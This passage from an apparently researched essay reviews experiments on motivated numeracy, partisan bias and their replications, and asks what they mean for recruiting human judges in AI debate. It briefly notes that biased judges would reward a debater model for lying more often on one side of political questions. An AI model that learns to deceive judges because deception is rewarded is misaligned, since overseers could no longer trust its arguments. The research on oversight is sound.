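A numerate liberal who sees that crime fell in 223 of the cities with a ban expects that result, so she accepts it and gets the wrong answer. If she instead sees that crime rose in 223 of those cities, she looks for a mistake, works out the proportions, and correctly concludes that cities without a ban did even worse. A numerate conservative gets the first version right and the second wrong. A less numerate person may dislike the unwelcome answer just as much but is less likely to know how to find the error in it.

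This fits the pattern of answers well, but Kahan and colleagues inferred it from the answers alone. They didn't time the participants or ask what they were thinking, though researchers had done both in an earlier pair of experiments.

### Political knowledge and the reading of arguments

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) had students evaluate real political arguments, which is closer to a debate judge's work than reading a table of numbers. The students came from introductory political science courses at Stony Brook University, with 126 in the first experiment and 136 in the second. Each rated the strength of eight arguments about gun control or affirmative action, four on each side, taken from the publications of political parties and interest groups. They were told to set their feelings aside and rate the arguments fairly, and they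 expected to have to explain the controversy to others afterwards. A 17-question quiz measured their political knowledge, with questions such as what share of Congress is needed to override a presidential veto.

Taber and Lodge then measured how closely a student's ratings followed the student's initial opinion. On their scale, 0 means the opinion made no difference, and higher numbers mean more bias.

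| Issue and experiment | Least knowledgeable third | Most knowledgeable third |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action, first | −0.23 (not significant) | 0.67 |
| Affirmative action, second | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.51 |
| Gun control, first | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Gun control, second | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.48 |

In three of the four comparisons, only the knowledgeable students showed a clear bias, and in the fourth, both groups were about equally biased. Each number is based on about 20 students. Taber and Lodge also tested the difference between the groups directly and found it significant for affirmative action but at best marginally so for gun control.

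The reading times and thoughts are more informative about the mechanism. Students who knew a lot about politics or had strong opinions spent four to seven seconds (25% to 50%) longer on arguments against their own view than on arguments for it. In the second experiment, students also wrote down what had come to mind as they read. Arguments they disagreed with prompted more thoughts, nearly all of them critical, and this pattern was strongest among the knowledgeable. Taber and Lodge conclude that knowledge helps people argue against what they disagree with. They think the less knowledgeable have less motivation and fewer means to defend their opinions, not that they are fairer.

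In another task, the students chose eight of sixteen hidden arguments to read, knowing only which organisation had written each. The most knowledgeable chose arguments from their own side 70% to 75% of the time. This preference matters less in AI debate, where the judge reads both sides, but reading both sides didn't bring the students' opinions closer together either. After rating four arguments for affirmative action and four against, the most knowledgeable third held opinions about 27% more extreme than before, and the least knowledgeable third about 20% more extreme, so political knowledge made little difference on this measure.

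### Reflective people and a flattering test

Numeracy and political knowledge both give people material for their arguments. A disposition to stop and think might work differently, since someone who distrusts their first impressions could also distrust the partisan ones.

In *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, Kahan (2013) examined this with a national sample of 1,750 American adults. They took the Cognitive Reflection Test and then said whether they thought it was a valid measure of how reflective and open-minded a person is. Before judging the test, some read that people who accept climate change tend to score higher on it, others read that climate sceptics score higher, and a control group read neither claim.

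Democrats rated the Cognitive Reflection Test more highly when they believed that people who accept climate change score better on it, and Republicans did so when they believed that sceptics score better. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, this bias was greatest among the people with the highest scores. Kahan also found no meaningful connection between ideology and reflection, so neither side could attribute the other's bias to carelessness.

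The evidence here contained no calculation, so the result suggests that the effect goes beyond arithmetic. Kahan and colleagues think that a casual reader could easily have missed what the claim about the test implied for the two sides. A reflective reader would notice the insult to their own group and have the skill to find fault with the test. Reflective people may also have had firmer views about who is open-minded, and relied on them.

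### Surveys of climate and education

Two further studies didn't give participants any evidence to judge. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, surveyed Americans about the risks of climate change and tested their science knowledge and numeracy. Across the whole sample, scores were almost unrelated to concern. The Cultural Cognition Project reports a correlation of −0.09, and says that people who were less worried about the climate answered an average of 12.6 of the 22 questions correctly, against 12.3 for those who were more worried. But the higher people scored, the more they divided along cultural lines over climate risk.

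Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) reported a similar pattern for education. On climate change and stem cell research, the beliefs of liberals and conservatives lie further apart the more education they have. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy*, a paper about attitudes to immigration, compares the pattern in such research to a funnel. The pattern doesn't appear on every scientific topic. Drummond and Fischhoff found less polarization over nanotechnology than over climate change, which fits the claim that only some questions become signs of group membership.

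These surveys are weak evidence of biased reasoning because a correlation between education and polarization can have other causes. Educated people follow politics more closely, so they are more likely to know which belief belongs to which party. They may also read more, and liberals and conservatives read different things. Two people could therefore reach very different beliefs even if each weighed what they read fairly.

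Kahan and colleagues randomly assigned which version of the gun data each person saw, so the difference between the versions must have caused the difference in how partisans answered. But researchers can't randomly assign numeracy. Numerate people may also be more educated, more interested in politics or more attached to their party, and any of these could explain their greater polarization. Taber and Lodge call their design quasi-experimental for this reason. Even the experimental evidence for the political sophistication effect is therefore partly correlational. It shows that skilled people are more biased in some settings, but not whether their skill is the cause.

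### A panel of highly educated judges

If the motivated numeracy thesis is right, debate judges recruited for their advanced degrees and high numeracy scores should do better than ordinary judges on questions unrelated to group identity. Their advantage on politically charged questions should appear mainly when the truth suits their side.

In the gun experiment, highly numerate participants were right about 79% of the time on congenial data and 33% on uncongenial data. If 25 judges, all from one party, read data the same way and voted independently, their majority would almost always be right about congenial data but would be right only 4% of the time about uncongenial data.

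Hiring less numerate judges would not help, since less numerate participants were right only 27% of the time on uncongenial data and also did worse than the highly numerate on congenial data. Mixing the parties would help more. In a group with equal numbers of highly numerate liberals and conservatives, about 66% would have been right when the data linked the ban to more crime and 46% when they linked it to less, compared with about 49% and 30% in a similarly mixed but less numerate group. A mixed panel of skilled judges would disagree more than a less numerate one but be right more often. *Understanding factual belief polarization* describes a similar combination outside the laboratory, where well-informed government officials hold more accurate beliefs than ordinary citizens, though on some issues their beliefs are more closely aligned with their party.

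A developer could also select judges for a trait other than numeracy or education, such as insight into their own interpretation of evidence. *Contested science* reports that people with more of this insight were less likely to polarize, meaning to become more extreme in their existing view after seeing evidence. Only about 12% of participants in that study polarized on climate change, and about 9% on nanotechnology. Kahan and colleagues allow that some disposition may protect people from partisan reasoning, but they think it is rare and distinct from numeracy.

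The largest difference between these experiments and AI debate is that a debate judge hears from both sides. Numerate liberals who accepted the first impression that the ban worked had nobody to tell them that crime fell in 75% of the cities with a ban and 84% of those without. An honest debater could point this out in one sentence, and the judge could easily check it. If numerate judges go wrong mainly because they don't recheck answers they like, debate should correct many of their errors, perhaps more than it would for judges who can't follow the arithmetic.

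Taber and Lodge's experiments give reason for caution, because the students in them did look closely at arguments they disliked, but used the time to attack them. A numerate judge who has heard the correct percentages can still object that cities choose whether to ban guns, so cities with a ban may already have differed from the others. The objection is sound whether the figures favor the ban or count against it. Motivated numeracy implies that the judge will think of it mainly when the figures are unwelcome, and in a debate the dishonest side can raise it then.

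## Whether motivated numeracy replicates

The gun-ban experiment by Kahan and colleagues supports two claims. The first is that people interpret data more accurately when the correct answer is congenial to them. The second is that this difference in accuracy, the congeniality gap, widens with numeracy. Only the second claim makes it look risky for a developer to hire the most numerate judges available, and that is the claim other researchers have had trouble reproducing.

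Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, report that they reproduced the motivated numeracy effect but found no extra polarization among their most numerate participants. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list one successful independent replication, six failures and three mixed results before their own test. This count doesn't settle much, because it gives a study of a few dozen students the same weight as a study of a national sample.

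### Seventy-six students at Brown

Ballarini and Sloman (2017) reported an early failure to replicate motivated numeracy in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*. They gave 76 Brown University undergraduates nine invented studies to interpret, six on political subjects and three on neutral ones such as the skin cream. The results appeared as tables, histograms or scatterplots, with labels varied at random so that either conclusion could be correct. Four of the nine problems were unusable because between 91% and 99% of the students got each scatterplot right and few had strong opinions about taxing coal. That left three political problems, on gun control, affirmative action and anti-bias training for the police, and two neutral ones.

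Ballarini and Sloman also dropped 21 students who had not seen all three kinds of problem (neutral, congenial and uncongenial), which left 55. The students showed a clear congeniality gap. Among those who got no help with the data, the gap was about 25 percentage points in both the more numerate and the less numerate half, so there was no sign that it widened with numeracy.

Kahan and Ellen Peters, who worked together on the original experiment, replied in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Rumors of the “Non-Replication” of the “Motivated Numeracy Effect” are Greatly Exaggerated*. They objected that the Brown study had too little statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. They also reported that they had replicated the effect in a large online sample, though a replication by the original team is weaker support than an independent one.

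Mark Brandt, a psychologist who helped write guidelines for replications, explained that giving each student several problems didn't make up for having so few students. Extra problems make the measurement of each student's answers more precise, but numeracy and politics vary between people, so researchers need many people who differ in both to estimate their effects. Only 1% of the Brown students were conservative. The students' average numeracy score was 6.25 out of 9, against 3.7 on a similar test in the original sample, so many of the "less numerate" students would have been in the more numerate half of the original sample.

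Steven Sloman accepted much of this. In emails that Kahan passed on to Gelman, Sloman conceded that the sample was "wildly smaller" and that, with so few conservatives, he and Ballarini had tested only half the hypothesis. He still stood by the report because they had expected to see the original pattern and had not. Gelman agreed with Kahan about the word "replicate" and thought the study might be too noisy to be very informative, which seems right. One of Gelman's readers added that the original study was weak too. That is also fair, since its evidence for the widening was barely statistically significant.

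### Why a widening is hard to detect

Suppose researchers show congenial data to half of N people and uncongenial data to the other half. To measure the congeniality gap, they subtract one half's accuracy from the other's. To measure the widening, they must split each half again by numeracy, work out one gap for the more numerate and another for the less numerate, and subtract those. Each gap now rests on half as many people, and the final figure contains the sampling errors of both. If σ is the standard deviation of a single answer (about 0.5 when half the answers are right), the standard errors are roughly:

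- congeniality gap: 2σ/√N
- widening: 4σ/√N

The standard error of the widening is twice that of the gap. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, so a widening as large as the gap needs four times the sample, and a widening half as large needs sixteen times. For an 80% chance of detection, a 10-point gap takes about 780 people, a 10-point widening about 3,100, and a 5-point widening about 12,500. Researchers can do somewhat better by using the full numeracy scale instead of splitting it in the middle, but the widening remains much harder to measure than the gap.

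When planning a study, it is easy to overlook that a sample large enough to detect a main effect may be too small to detect an interaction, where one factor changes the effect of another. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, calculated that with 250 people in each group they would have a 99.6% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 50% accuracy. They note that this calculation covers a main effect and not interactions. The same 500 people would give only about a 60% chance of detecting a 20-point widening of a gap in accuracy, and about a 20% chance of detecting a 10-point widening.

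A commenter on Gelman's blog recalls a teaching example from the psychologists Rosenthal and Rosnow. Jones finds a significant effect (t = 2.21 with 58 degrees of freedom, p = 0.03). Smith repeats the study with fewer people, gets t = 1.19 with 18 degrees of freedom (p = 0.25), and announces a failure to replicate. The two effects are nearly the same size, about 0.58 and 0.56 standard deviations, so Smith's result is consistent with Jones's. It wasn't significant because Smith tested too few people.

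Accuracy also can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, which distorts comparisons between gaps. Suppose three groups are equally biased, so that congenial data multiply everyone's odds of a correct answer by 2.7.

| Accuracy on uncongenial data | Accuracy on congenial data | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 13 points |
| 38% | 62% | 24 points |
| 90% | 96% | 6 points |

If a problem is so hard that almost no readers with low numeracy solve either version, a floor effect keeps the gap between versions small for them, and the gap appears to widen with numeracy even though the bias is the same. If the problem is so easy that numerate readers nearly always solve it, a ceiling effect shrinks their gap and can hide a real widening.

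A floor effect doesn't seem to explain the whole result of the original experiment. It is reasonable to suspect one, since both shortcuts led to the wrong answer and less numerate people were right about uncongenial data only 27% of the time. But based on the percentages implied by Kahan and colleagues' model, congenial data multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3 among the less numerate and by more than 7 among the highly numerate. A floor effect alone would have left those two multipliers about equal.

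### Larger samples and more issues

Baker and colleagues (2020) gave participants easy, intermediate or difficult versions of tables like the original ones, according to Gustafsson and colleagues. The easier versions had rounder numbers and showed the totals. The 1,202 participants came from Mechanical Turk, and each solved six problems, four of them political: gun control, Obamacare, automatic enrolment in welfare, and climate change. At every level of difficulty, participants did better when the answer was congenial. Numeracy improved their accuracy on congenial and uncongenial problems alike and did not change the gap between the two.

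Baker and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their design. By an oversight, a participant who looked only across the top row would get every problem right, whereas in the original that shortcut always gave the wrong answer. If the gap widens because numerate people check only the answers they dislike, this experiment is a weak test of the widening, because it removed the error that checking would have caught. Surprisingly, the congeniality gap persisted on these easy problems. Many numerate participants almost certainly saw the correct answer, so some of the errors may come from people rejecting the data, or reporting what they already believed, instead of miscalculating.

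Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, recorded their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing an analysis to get the result they want. According to Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, the replication had 3,000 participants and found no general interaction between ideology and numeracy. Stagnaro and colleagues put it among the mixed results, but three of its authors later treated it as a failure to find motivated numeracy, in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*.

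Stagnaro and colleagues ran the best single test. Kahan had argued that failures to replicate might come from small convenience samples, made up of whoever is easiest to recruit, so Stagnaro's team used AmeriSpeak, a panel that the research organisation NORC recruits at random from American households. They confirmed with one of the original authors that it was representative enough. In January 2022, 2,355 people each read one table with the original study's numbers. The table was about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes, which had all sharply divided Democrats and Republicans in a pretest.

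People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data were congenial, so the congeniality gap replicated. The widening of that gap with numeracy did not replicate. In the regression, numeracy improved accuracy almost equally on congenial data (a coefficient of 0.111) and uncongenial data (0.110). The estimated widening was 0.002, with a lower confidence limit of −0.04. The printed upper limit is 0.0043, which looks like a misprint for 0.043, since the interval should be roughly symmetrical.

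If numeracy had barely helped with uncongenial data, as in the original experiment, the widening would have been close to 0.11, the whole benefit of numeracy. The interval ends well below that with either upper limit, though a widening of 0.03 would still fit the data if the upper limit is 0.043.

On gun control, less numerate people had a congeniality gap of 19 points and more numerate people a gap of only 2, the reverse of the original pattern. This does not establish that numeracy removes bias about guns, because each issue had fewer than 500 readers, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089), and the figures for taxes leaned the other way by about as much (p = 0.069). With five issues and samples this small, some scatter in both directions is to be expected.

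Yu and Opfer tested guns and skin cream again with 1,000 American adults from Mechanical Turk. They too found a congeniality gap, but numeracy didn't significantly widen it when they measured congeniality by political outlook. They then calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit two hypotheses and, unlike a significance test, can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence. The factor was 1.66 in favour of including the interaction between politics, numeracy and problem type, which is close to no evidence either way. When they measured congeniality by each person's prior beliefs about gun control, numeracy did widen the gap. But it also widened the gap for skin cream, on which no party has a position, so party loyalty can't be the general explanation.

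Three things count against relying on these data. Yu and Opfer preregistered the study only after collecting and analysing 429 responses. Overall accuracy was 49.9%, about what guessing would produce. Numerate participants also did worse than others whenever the correct answer was that the ban or the cream had worked, which is hard to explain if they were solving the task.

Three more studies using gun-control data, published together in December 2024 with a total of 2,799 participants, fit the larger pattern. In the first two, people were more likely to interpret the data correctly when it suited their politics. Numeracy predicted accuracy in both, but not the size of this bias.

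| Study | Participants | Congeniality gap? | Wider among the numerate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 US adults | Yes | Yes, just significant |
| Ballarini and Sloman | 76 US students, 55 in the main analysis | Yes | No, but far too few people |
| Baker and colleagues | 1,202 online workers | Yes | No, but the usual shortcut gave the right answer |
| Persson and colleagues | 3,000 | Lower accuracy on political than on neutral data | No general effect |
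| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 US adults, random sample | Yes, 9 points | No, with a precise estimate near zero |
| Yu and Opfer | 1,000 US online workers | Yes | Inconclusive |

### Science literacy and climate change

Fischer, Huff and Said (2022) examined the similar claim that science literacy helps people interpret evidence about climate change in their own favour. In a US sample, they found the familiar pattern that beliefs were more divided among people who knew more science. Unlike the earlier surveys, their study also had participants interpret evidence about climate change and update their beliefs repeatedly. They found little evidence that science literacy drives the biased interpretation.

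That leaves more room for other explanations of the survey results, such as differences in what people have read. People whose beliefs are polarized for such reasons may still judge new evidence as fairly as anyone else, and judging new evidence fairly is most of a debate judge's work.

*Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024) reports a more ambiguous result. Participants evaluated two fictitious studies, and their attitudes biased their judgments. More numerate people were better at telling the two studies apart and treated them more equally overall. Numeracy did not significantly change how strongly attitudes biased people towards the study they agreed with, but the Bayes factors were inconclusive, so the experiment can't rule out that numeracy increases this bias.

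### What happens when someone explains the numbers

In most of these experiments, participants interpret the table on their own. Ballarini and Sloman made the task more like a debate for half their students, who read two or three competing interpretations of the data and chose the one that explained it best before answering. For gun control, one interpretation compared the number of cities in each group where crime had gone up, another compared rises with falls among the cities with a ban, and a third correctly compared the ratios.

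Choosing between interpretations reduced the congeniality gap from 25 points to 3 among more numerate students and from 26 to 11 among less numerate students. Reading the interpretations raised the more numerate students' accuracy from 43% to 68%, but the less numerate students' accuracy fell from 28% to 13%. The reduction in the less numerate students' gap therefore looks like a floor effect, since students who get nearly everything wrong can't show much of a gap.

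The first is more encouraging for AI debate, because an honest debater would supply this kind of explanation. It suggests that numerate people can recognise a correct but unwelcome reading when they are shown it, even if they wouldn't have produced it themselves. But the sample was tiny, and about a third of the numerate students in this condition suspected that the study was about bias, which may have made them more careful. The students also read short neutral descriptions, whereas a dishonest debater would choose the most persuasive wrong reading and argue for it.

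Gustafsson and colleagues tested two ways of helping people interpret data from an invented study of whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms affected support for extremism. All participants first tried the problem unaided, and they did better when the answer suited their ideology. In one experiment, with 974 people in Britain, the researchers then explained how to calculate the proportions, which reduced the bias only slightly. In the other, they printed the percentages next to the raw numbers, and the bias fell substantially.

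The comparison suggests that a debater should do the arithmetic for the judge instead of explaining how to do it. Yu and Opfer found that a simpler display also helps. When they drew the proportions as shaded lines, 56% of people answered correctly, compared with 43% when they used a table, and the improvement was about the same for political data about guns as for data about skin cream. A clearer display makes judges more accurate, but they may be just as biased as before.

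### How much of each claim is left

The congeniality gap is well established. It appeared on several issues, in students and in random samples of the public, and on both easy and hard problems. It also extends well beyond tables of numbers. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto, 2018), a meta-analysis of partisan bias, found an average effect of r = 0.245, with almost no difference between liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). These experiments mostly can't show whether identity protection causes the gap, because people's prior beliefs about guns and taxes could also produce it.

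The gap may be much smaller than the original experiment suggests. Stagnaro and colleagues found a gap of 9 points, compared with 25 to 45 in the original. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the original ones are model estimates for clear partisans on a single issue. But the 9-point figure is probably the better guide to a typical judge on a typical political question.

The widening has not held up as a general rule about how people read data tables. In the most careful test, numeracy helped with unwelcome data as much as with welcome data. There could still be a small widening, or a larger one on particular issues or on problems where a tempting shortcut leads everyone to the wrong answer. A proper test would need many thousands of participants per issue, and perhaps nobody will think it worth the money.

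The evidence for the broader political sophistication effect is stronger than the evidence for motivated numeracy, its most famous example. A meta-analysis of experiments in which people judged whether news was true found that more analytical thinkers did better overall but were also more inclined to believe news that suited their party. In Taber and Lodge's experiments, where students also judged verbal claims, those who knew more about politics showed more bias. Debate judges read arguments, so a failed replication with tables doesn't entirely remove the concern about sophisticated judges.

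If numeracy didn't help people judge uncongenial data, as the original experiment suggested, a developer who hired numerate judges would gain nothing on the questions where judges are most likely to go wrong. If Stagnaro and colleagues are right, numerate judges are better on those questions too. Suppose, for illustration, that less numerate judges are right 55% of the time on congenial data and 45% on uncongenial data, and that numerate judges are right 65% and 55% of the time. If 25 less numerate judges from one party voted independently, the majority would be right 69% of the time on congenial data and 31% on uncongenial data. For 25 numerate judges from that party, the figures would be 94% and 69%.

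But the numerate judges in this example are exactly as biased as the others. When a study finds that numeracy doesn't make the bias worse, people sometimes misread the null result as showing that numerate people are unbiased. With the numerate panel, a false answer would win 6% of debates when the truth suits the judges' party and 31% when it doesn't. A debater trained on those verdicts would still be rewarded more often for lying on one side of a political question than on the other.

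## Telling identity protection apart from prior belief

The congeniality gap could come from group loyalty, from people judging new evidence by what they already believe, or from both. Someone with good reason to think that gun bans cut crime should be slower to accept a study that finds the opposite, whatever their party.

### How far evidence should move a judge

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. It is simplest with odds, where a probability of 80% is 4 to 1 and a probability of 20% is 1 to 4:

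odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose Judge A thinks there is an 80% chance that a handgun ban reduces crime, and Judge B thinks there is a 20% chance. Both read a study whose result is four times as probable if the ban reduces crime as if it doesn't.

| | Belief before | Odds before | Odds after | Belief after |
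|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80% | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Judge B | 20% | 1 to 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The judges still disagree, but both moved in the same direction, multiplying their odds by four. A second, independent study of the same strength would take the judges to 98% and 80%.

If Judge B belongs to a group that opposes gun bans and is protecting her place in it, she gives the study a likelihood ratio of 1 and stays at 20%. She might even treat the study as evidence that the ban fails, give it a ratio of one half, and drop to 11%.

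A widening gap in percentage points between people who see the same evidence is a poor guide to whether they are biased. Two unbiased judges who start at 50% and 5% can read the same study and end at 80% and 17%, which widens the gap from 45 points to 63.

Kahan distinguishes confirmation bias, in which the judge's existing belief distorts the likelihood ratio, from identity protection, in which her group's position distorts it. On a divisive question, the two biases usually push the ratio in the same direction, because most people already believe what their group believes.

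### Reasonable distrust

People also rarely know how reliable a source is, and a surprising claim is some evidence that the source is unreliable. Bago, Rand and Pennycook point out in *Reasoning about climate change* (2023) that it can be rational to conclude that a source is unreliable rather than that much of what you believe about a subject is wrong.

Suppose, for example, that both judges think there is a 60% chance that the researchers behind the gun study always find the truth, and a 40% chance that they are equally likely to report either result. The chance that the researchers report success is then 80% if the ban works (60% plus half of 40%) and 20% if it fails (half of 40%). Both judges therefore give a report of success a likelihood ratio of 4, as before.

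But they form different opinions of the researchers. Judge A, who expected the result, now gives them a 71% chance of being reliable, while Judge B gives them 38%. If the same researchers publish on an unrelated subject, Judge A should give their report a likelihood ratio of about 5.8 and Judge B about 2.2. Someone who saw only these two ratios might accuse Judge B of bias, although she has followed Bayes' rule throughout.

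### Two studies of the death penalty

In the classic experiment on this subject, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979, *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*) asked 48 undergraduates to read about and rate two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Half the students favoured the penalty and half opposed it. One study compared states before and after they adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers switched which method produced which result, so a general preference for one method couldn't explain the ratings.

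Students on both sides thought the study that agreed with them was better conducted and more convincing. After reading both studies, they reported that their original views had grown stronger.

The ratings alone don't prove bias, since Judges A and B would also have disagreed about which researchers to trust. The strengthening of beliefs is harder to defend. Two equally strong studies with opposite results, with likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4, cancel out and should leave everyone's beliefs unchanged. Lord and colleagues similarly thought it defensible to doubt a study because its result was surprising, but not to then use the discounted evidence to support the belief that had justified discounting it.

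In the example, Judge A would make this mistake if she gave the welcome study a ratio of 5.8, because she now trusts its researchers more, and the unwelcome study a ratio of only 1/2.2. Her belief would rise from 80% to 91%, and Judge B's would fall from 20% to 9% in the same way. Both judges would have counted their prior belief twice. People can therefore polarize over mixed evidence without any loyalty to a group.

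The students in this experiment estimated how much their own opinions had changed, which people may do badly. Taber and Lodge, who measured opinions before and after, also found that the opinions became more extreme.

PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes a newer experiment in which distrust of a source is less likely to explain the results. Researchers wrote deliberately inconsistent arguments in left-leaning and right-leaning versions, which used essentially the same sentences in a different order but reached different conclusions. Participants gave higher ratings to the version that matched their own politics. They seem to have judged the arguments by their conclusions. This habit is worrying in a debate judge, but it could come from prior belief as easily as from identity.

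### Two explanations with the same predictions

Kahan designed a test he calls the politically motivated reasoning paradigm. The researcher shows everyone the same evidence and randomly varies whether it supports or opposes their group's position. If people give the evidence more weight when it supports their group's position, Kahan concludes that they are protecting their identity. The gun-ban tables and the protest video both follow this design.

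For a liberal reader, swapping the column headings changes both whether the table threatens her group's position and whether it contradicts her beliefs about guns. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, raise this problem with the common designs in general, because the random assignment alters other influences on reasoning along with political motivation.

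Druckman and McGrath (2019) had applied a similar objection to climate research in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*. Suppose a Republican dismisses a report on global warming. She may not want it to be true, or she may want an accurate answer but consider climate scientists a poor source. Her response is the same in both cases, so most of the existing evidence can't distinguish them, a problem researchers call observational equivalence. The distinction matters in practice because a report from scientists she trusts might persuade her in the second case but not in the first.

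Even a null result is hard to interpret with this design. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* found that Republicans and Democrats were equally good at interpreting data about the pandemic, despite the bitter partisan conflict over it. The researchers suggested an explanation they admitted was ad hoc: the usual design conflates group identity with prior factual beliefs. They had noticed that the share of correct answers varied a great deal between scenarios with identical numbers, perhaps because some conclusions seemed more plausible than others to people in both parties.

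### Asking people what they already believe

The obvious remedy is to measure prior beliefs separately. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) did this in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* to re-examine the political sophistication effect. After accounting for people's prior factual beliefs, they found no sign that sophistication strengthened the influence of party. Instead, more reflective people relied more on their prior beliefs when evaluating new information.

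That evidence is still correlational. Bago, Pennycook and Rand therefore varied how much people could think. Their American participants rated six real arguments about climate change, three for and three against the view that people are causing it. Some had as long as they liked, while the others had 28 seconds per argument and had to remember a pattern of dots while reading.

Given time to think, only some Republicans became more favourable to the sceptical arguments. If careful thought serves group loyalty, all of them should have, whatever they believed about the climate.

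| Effect of time to think on agreement with sceptical arguments | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans who doubted human-caused climate change | +14 points | +14 points |
| Republicans who accepted it | −6 points | −6 points |

In the sample as a whole, too, thinking strengthened the influence of prior beliefs but not, measurably, that of party. It did not significantly change ratings of the arguments for human-caused climate change, perhaps because people had heard them before. In a follow-up with 4,733 people, Bago and colleagues found that thinking had the greatest effect on ratings of the least familiar arguments.

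Bago and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that people were not just defending their beliefs, since people doing that should work hardest where their beliefs are firmest. That inference seems weak, because people already have replies to familiar attacks and may have to work harder against a new one. Bago and colleagues accept that their experiment can't distinguish an honest attempt to fit new claims to old knowledge from an attempt to rationalise.

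Party still had some influence on the ratings after controlling for prior beliefs, although in the second study this was just short of significance. The estimate of party's influence may be too high, because one or two survey questions capture a person's beliefs about the climate only roughly, and some of what looks like party influence may be unmeasured belief. But it could also be too low. Party may have shaped those beliefs years earlier, through the news people watch or the leaders they trust, and controlling for the beliefs leaves that part of its influence out of the estimate.

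For debate, the direction of the effect matters more than whether it is called identity protection or prior belief. Extra thought made people who were wrong about the climate more sympathetic to bad arguments. Giving judges more time should therefore help mainly when their starting beliefs are sound.

### Motivation to reason

In *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, the philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) raise a different objection. Motivated numeracy doesn't replicate reliably, but they ask whether it would support Kahan's theory even if it did. Kahan defines motivated reasoning as a distorted weighting of evidence, and they examine whether his own account of what numerate people do with the gun-ban table involves such a distortion.

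On that account, a numerate liberal checks the arithmetic only when her first impression of the table is unwelcome. Loyalty motivates her to calculate but doesn't distort the calculation, which she does the same way as for the skin cream table. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre call this motivation to reason, as opposed to motivated reasoning.

Kahan and colleagues say that a numerate person doesn't check a welcome impression of the gun data because it doesn't threaten her. But the skin cream table doesn't threaten her either, and numerate people often check it, so something must discourage her from checking the gun data. She can't be avoiding the unwelcome answer, because she would have to do the arithmetic to know it was there. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre suggest that on a political subject she may be wary of what she might find. That would give her a motive for not reasoning, but it wouldn't distort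 the weight she gives to evidence she has understood.

They argue that if this could be how it happens, the numeracy effect isn't special evidence for identity protection, though they don't claim to know that it does happen this way. They also mention a simpler alternative, that numerate people may be better informed and so have, or think they have, stronger grounds for doubting a source that contradicts them.

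The distinction matters a lot for debate, even though a person who checks only bad news ends up with biased beliefs whatever we call the process. If a judge stops the arithmetic too early, the opposing debater can finish it. It is much harder to correct a judge who sees the right figures and then gives them too little weight.

### Giving people a new identity

Researchers can also create an identity that brings no prior beliefs with it. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) did this in two experiments with 1,411 Americans in total (*Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*). They gave participants a fake personality test, then randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team (Association for Psychological Science, *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*). Participants judged whether statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners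 than Greece" were true.

The analysis measured how well people could tell true statements from false ones separately from how readily they accepted statements at all. People accepted statements that flattered their own team more readily than statements that flattered the other team. They had been assigned to teams at random, so differences in prior knowledge could not explain this.

This is the cleanest evidence here that an identity alone can bias judgment. But it doesn't show that identity explains most of the bias in politics, where people have both an identity and years of accumulated beliefs. The participants were also guessing about trivia with no evidence to weigh, and it is easier to lean towards one's own side in a guess than to reject a good argument. Some may have just been supporting their team, without much conviction in their answers about Nobel prizes.

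Other studies find both influences together. In *Computational Mechanisms Underlying Partisan-Motivated Reasoning*, Derreumaux and Hughes (2023) had partisans judge politicians' honesty from fact-check scores. Participants started out assuming that their own side was more honest, and they also took in the scores selectively. *Group Identity and Belief Formation*, which used the 2020 US presidential election, likewise found that people started with biased beliefs and gave new information too little weight. It also found that they avoided sources from the other side.

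If there is a motive, it may not be the desire to avoid feeling bad. Petrova (2026), in *New research challenges a major theory about political bias*, reports a study in which strategies for managing emotions did not reduce the partisan divide over fact-checks. People could still be motivated to keep their standing in a group, because managing their emotions doesn't remove the risk of losing friends.

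### Paying for the right answer

All of this assumes that people give the answer they believe. But some may understand the table and still give their side's answer, to support their party or to show that they don't believe the study. Psychologists call this motivated responding, and paying people for accuracy is one way to detect it.

Khanna and Sood (2017) ran the experiment that Kahan called compelling, reported in *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning*. They showed people the gun-ban table, removed it, and only then offered some of them an extra 10 cents for the correct answer. Nobody could reread the data by then, so the money could change only what people reported or how hard they thought about what they remembered. A second task concerned the minimum wage and used percentages instead of raw counts.

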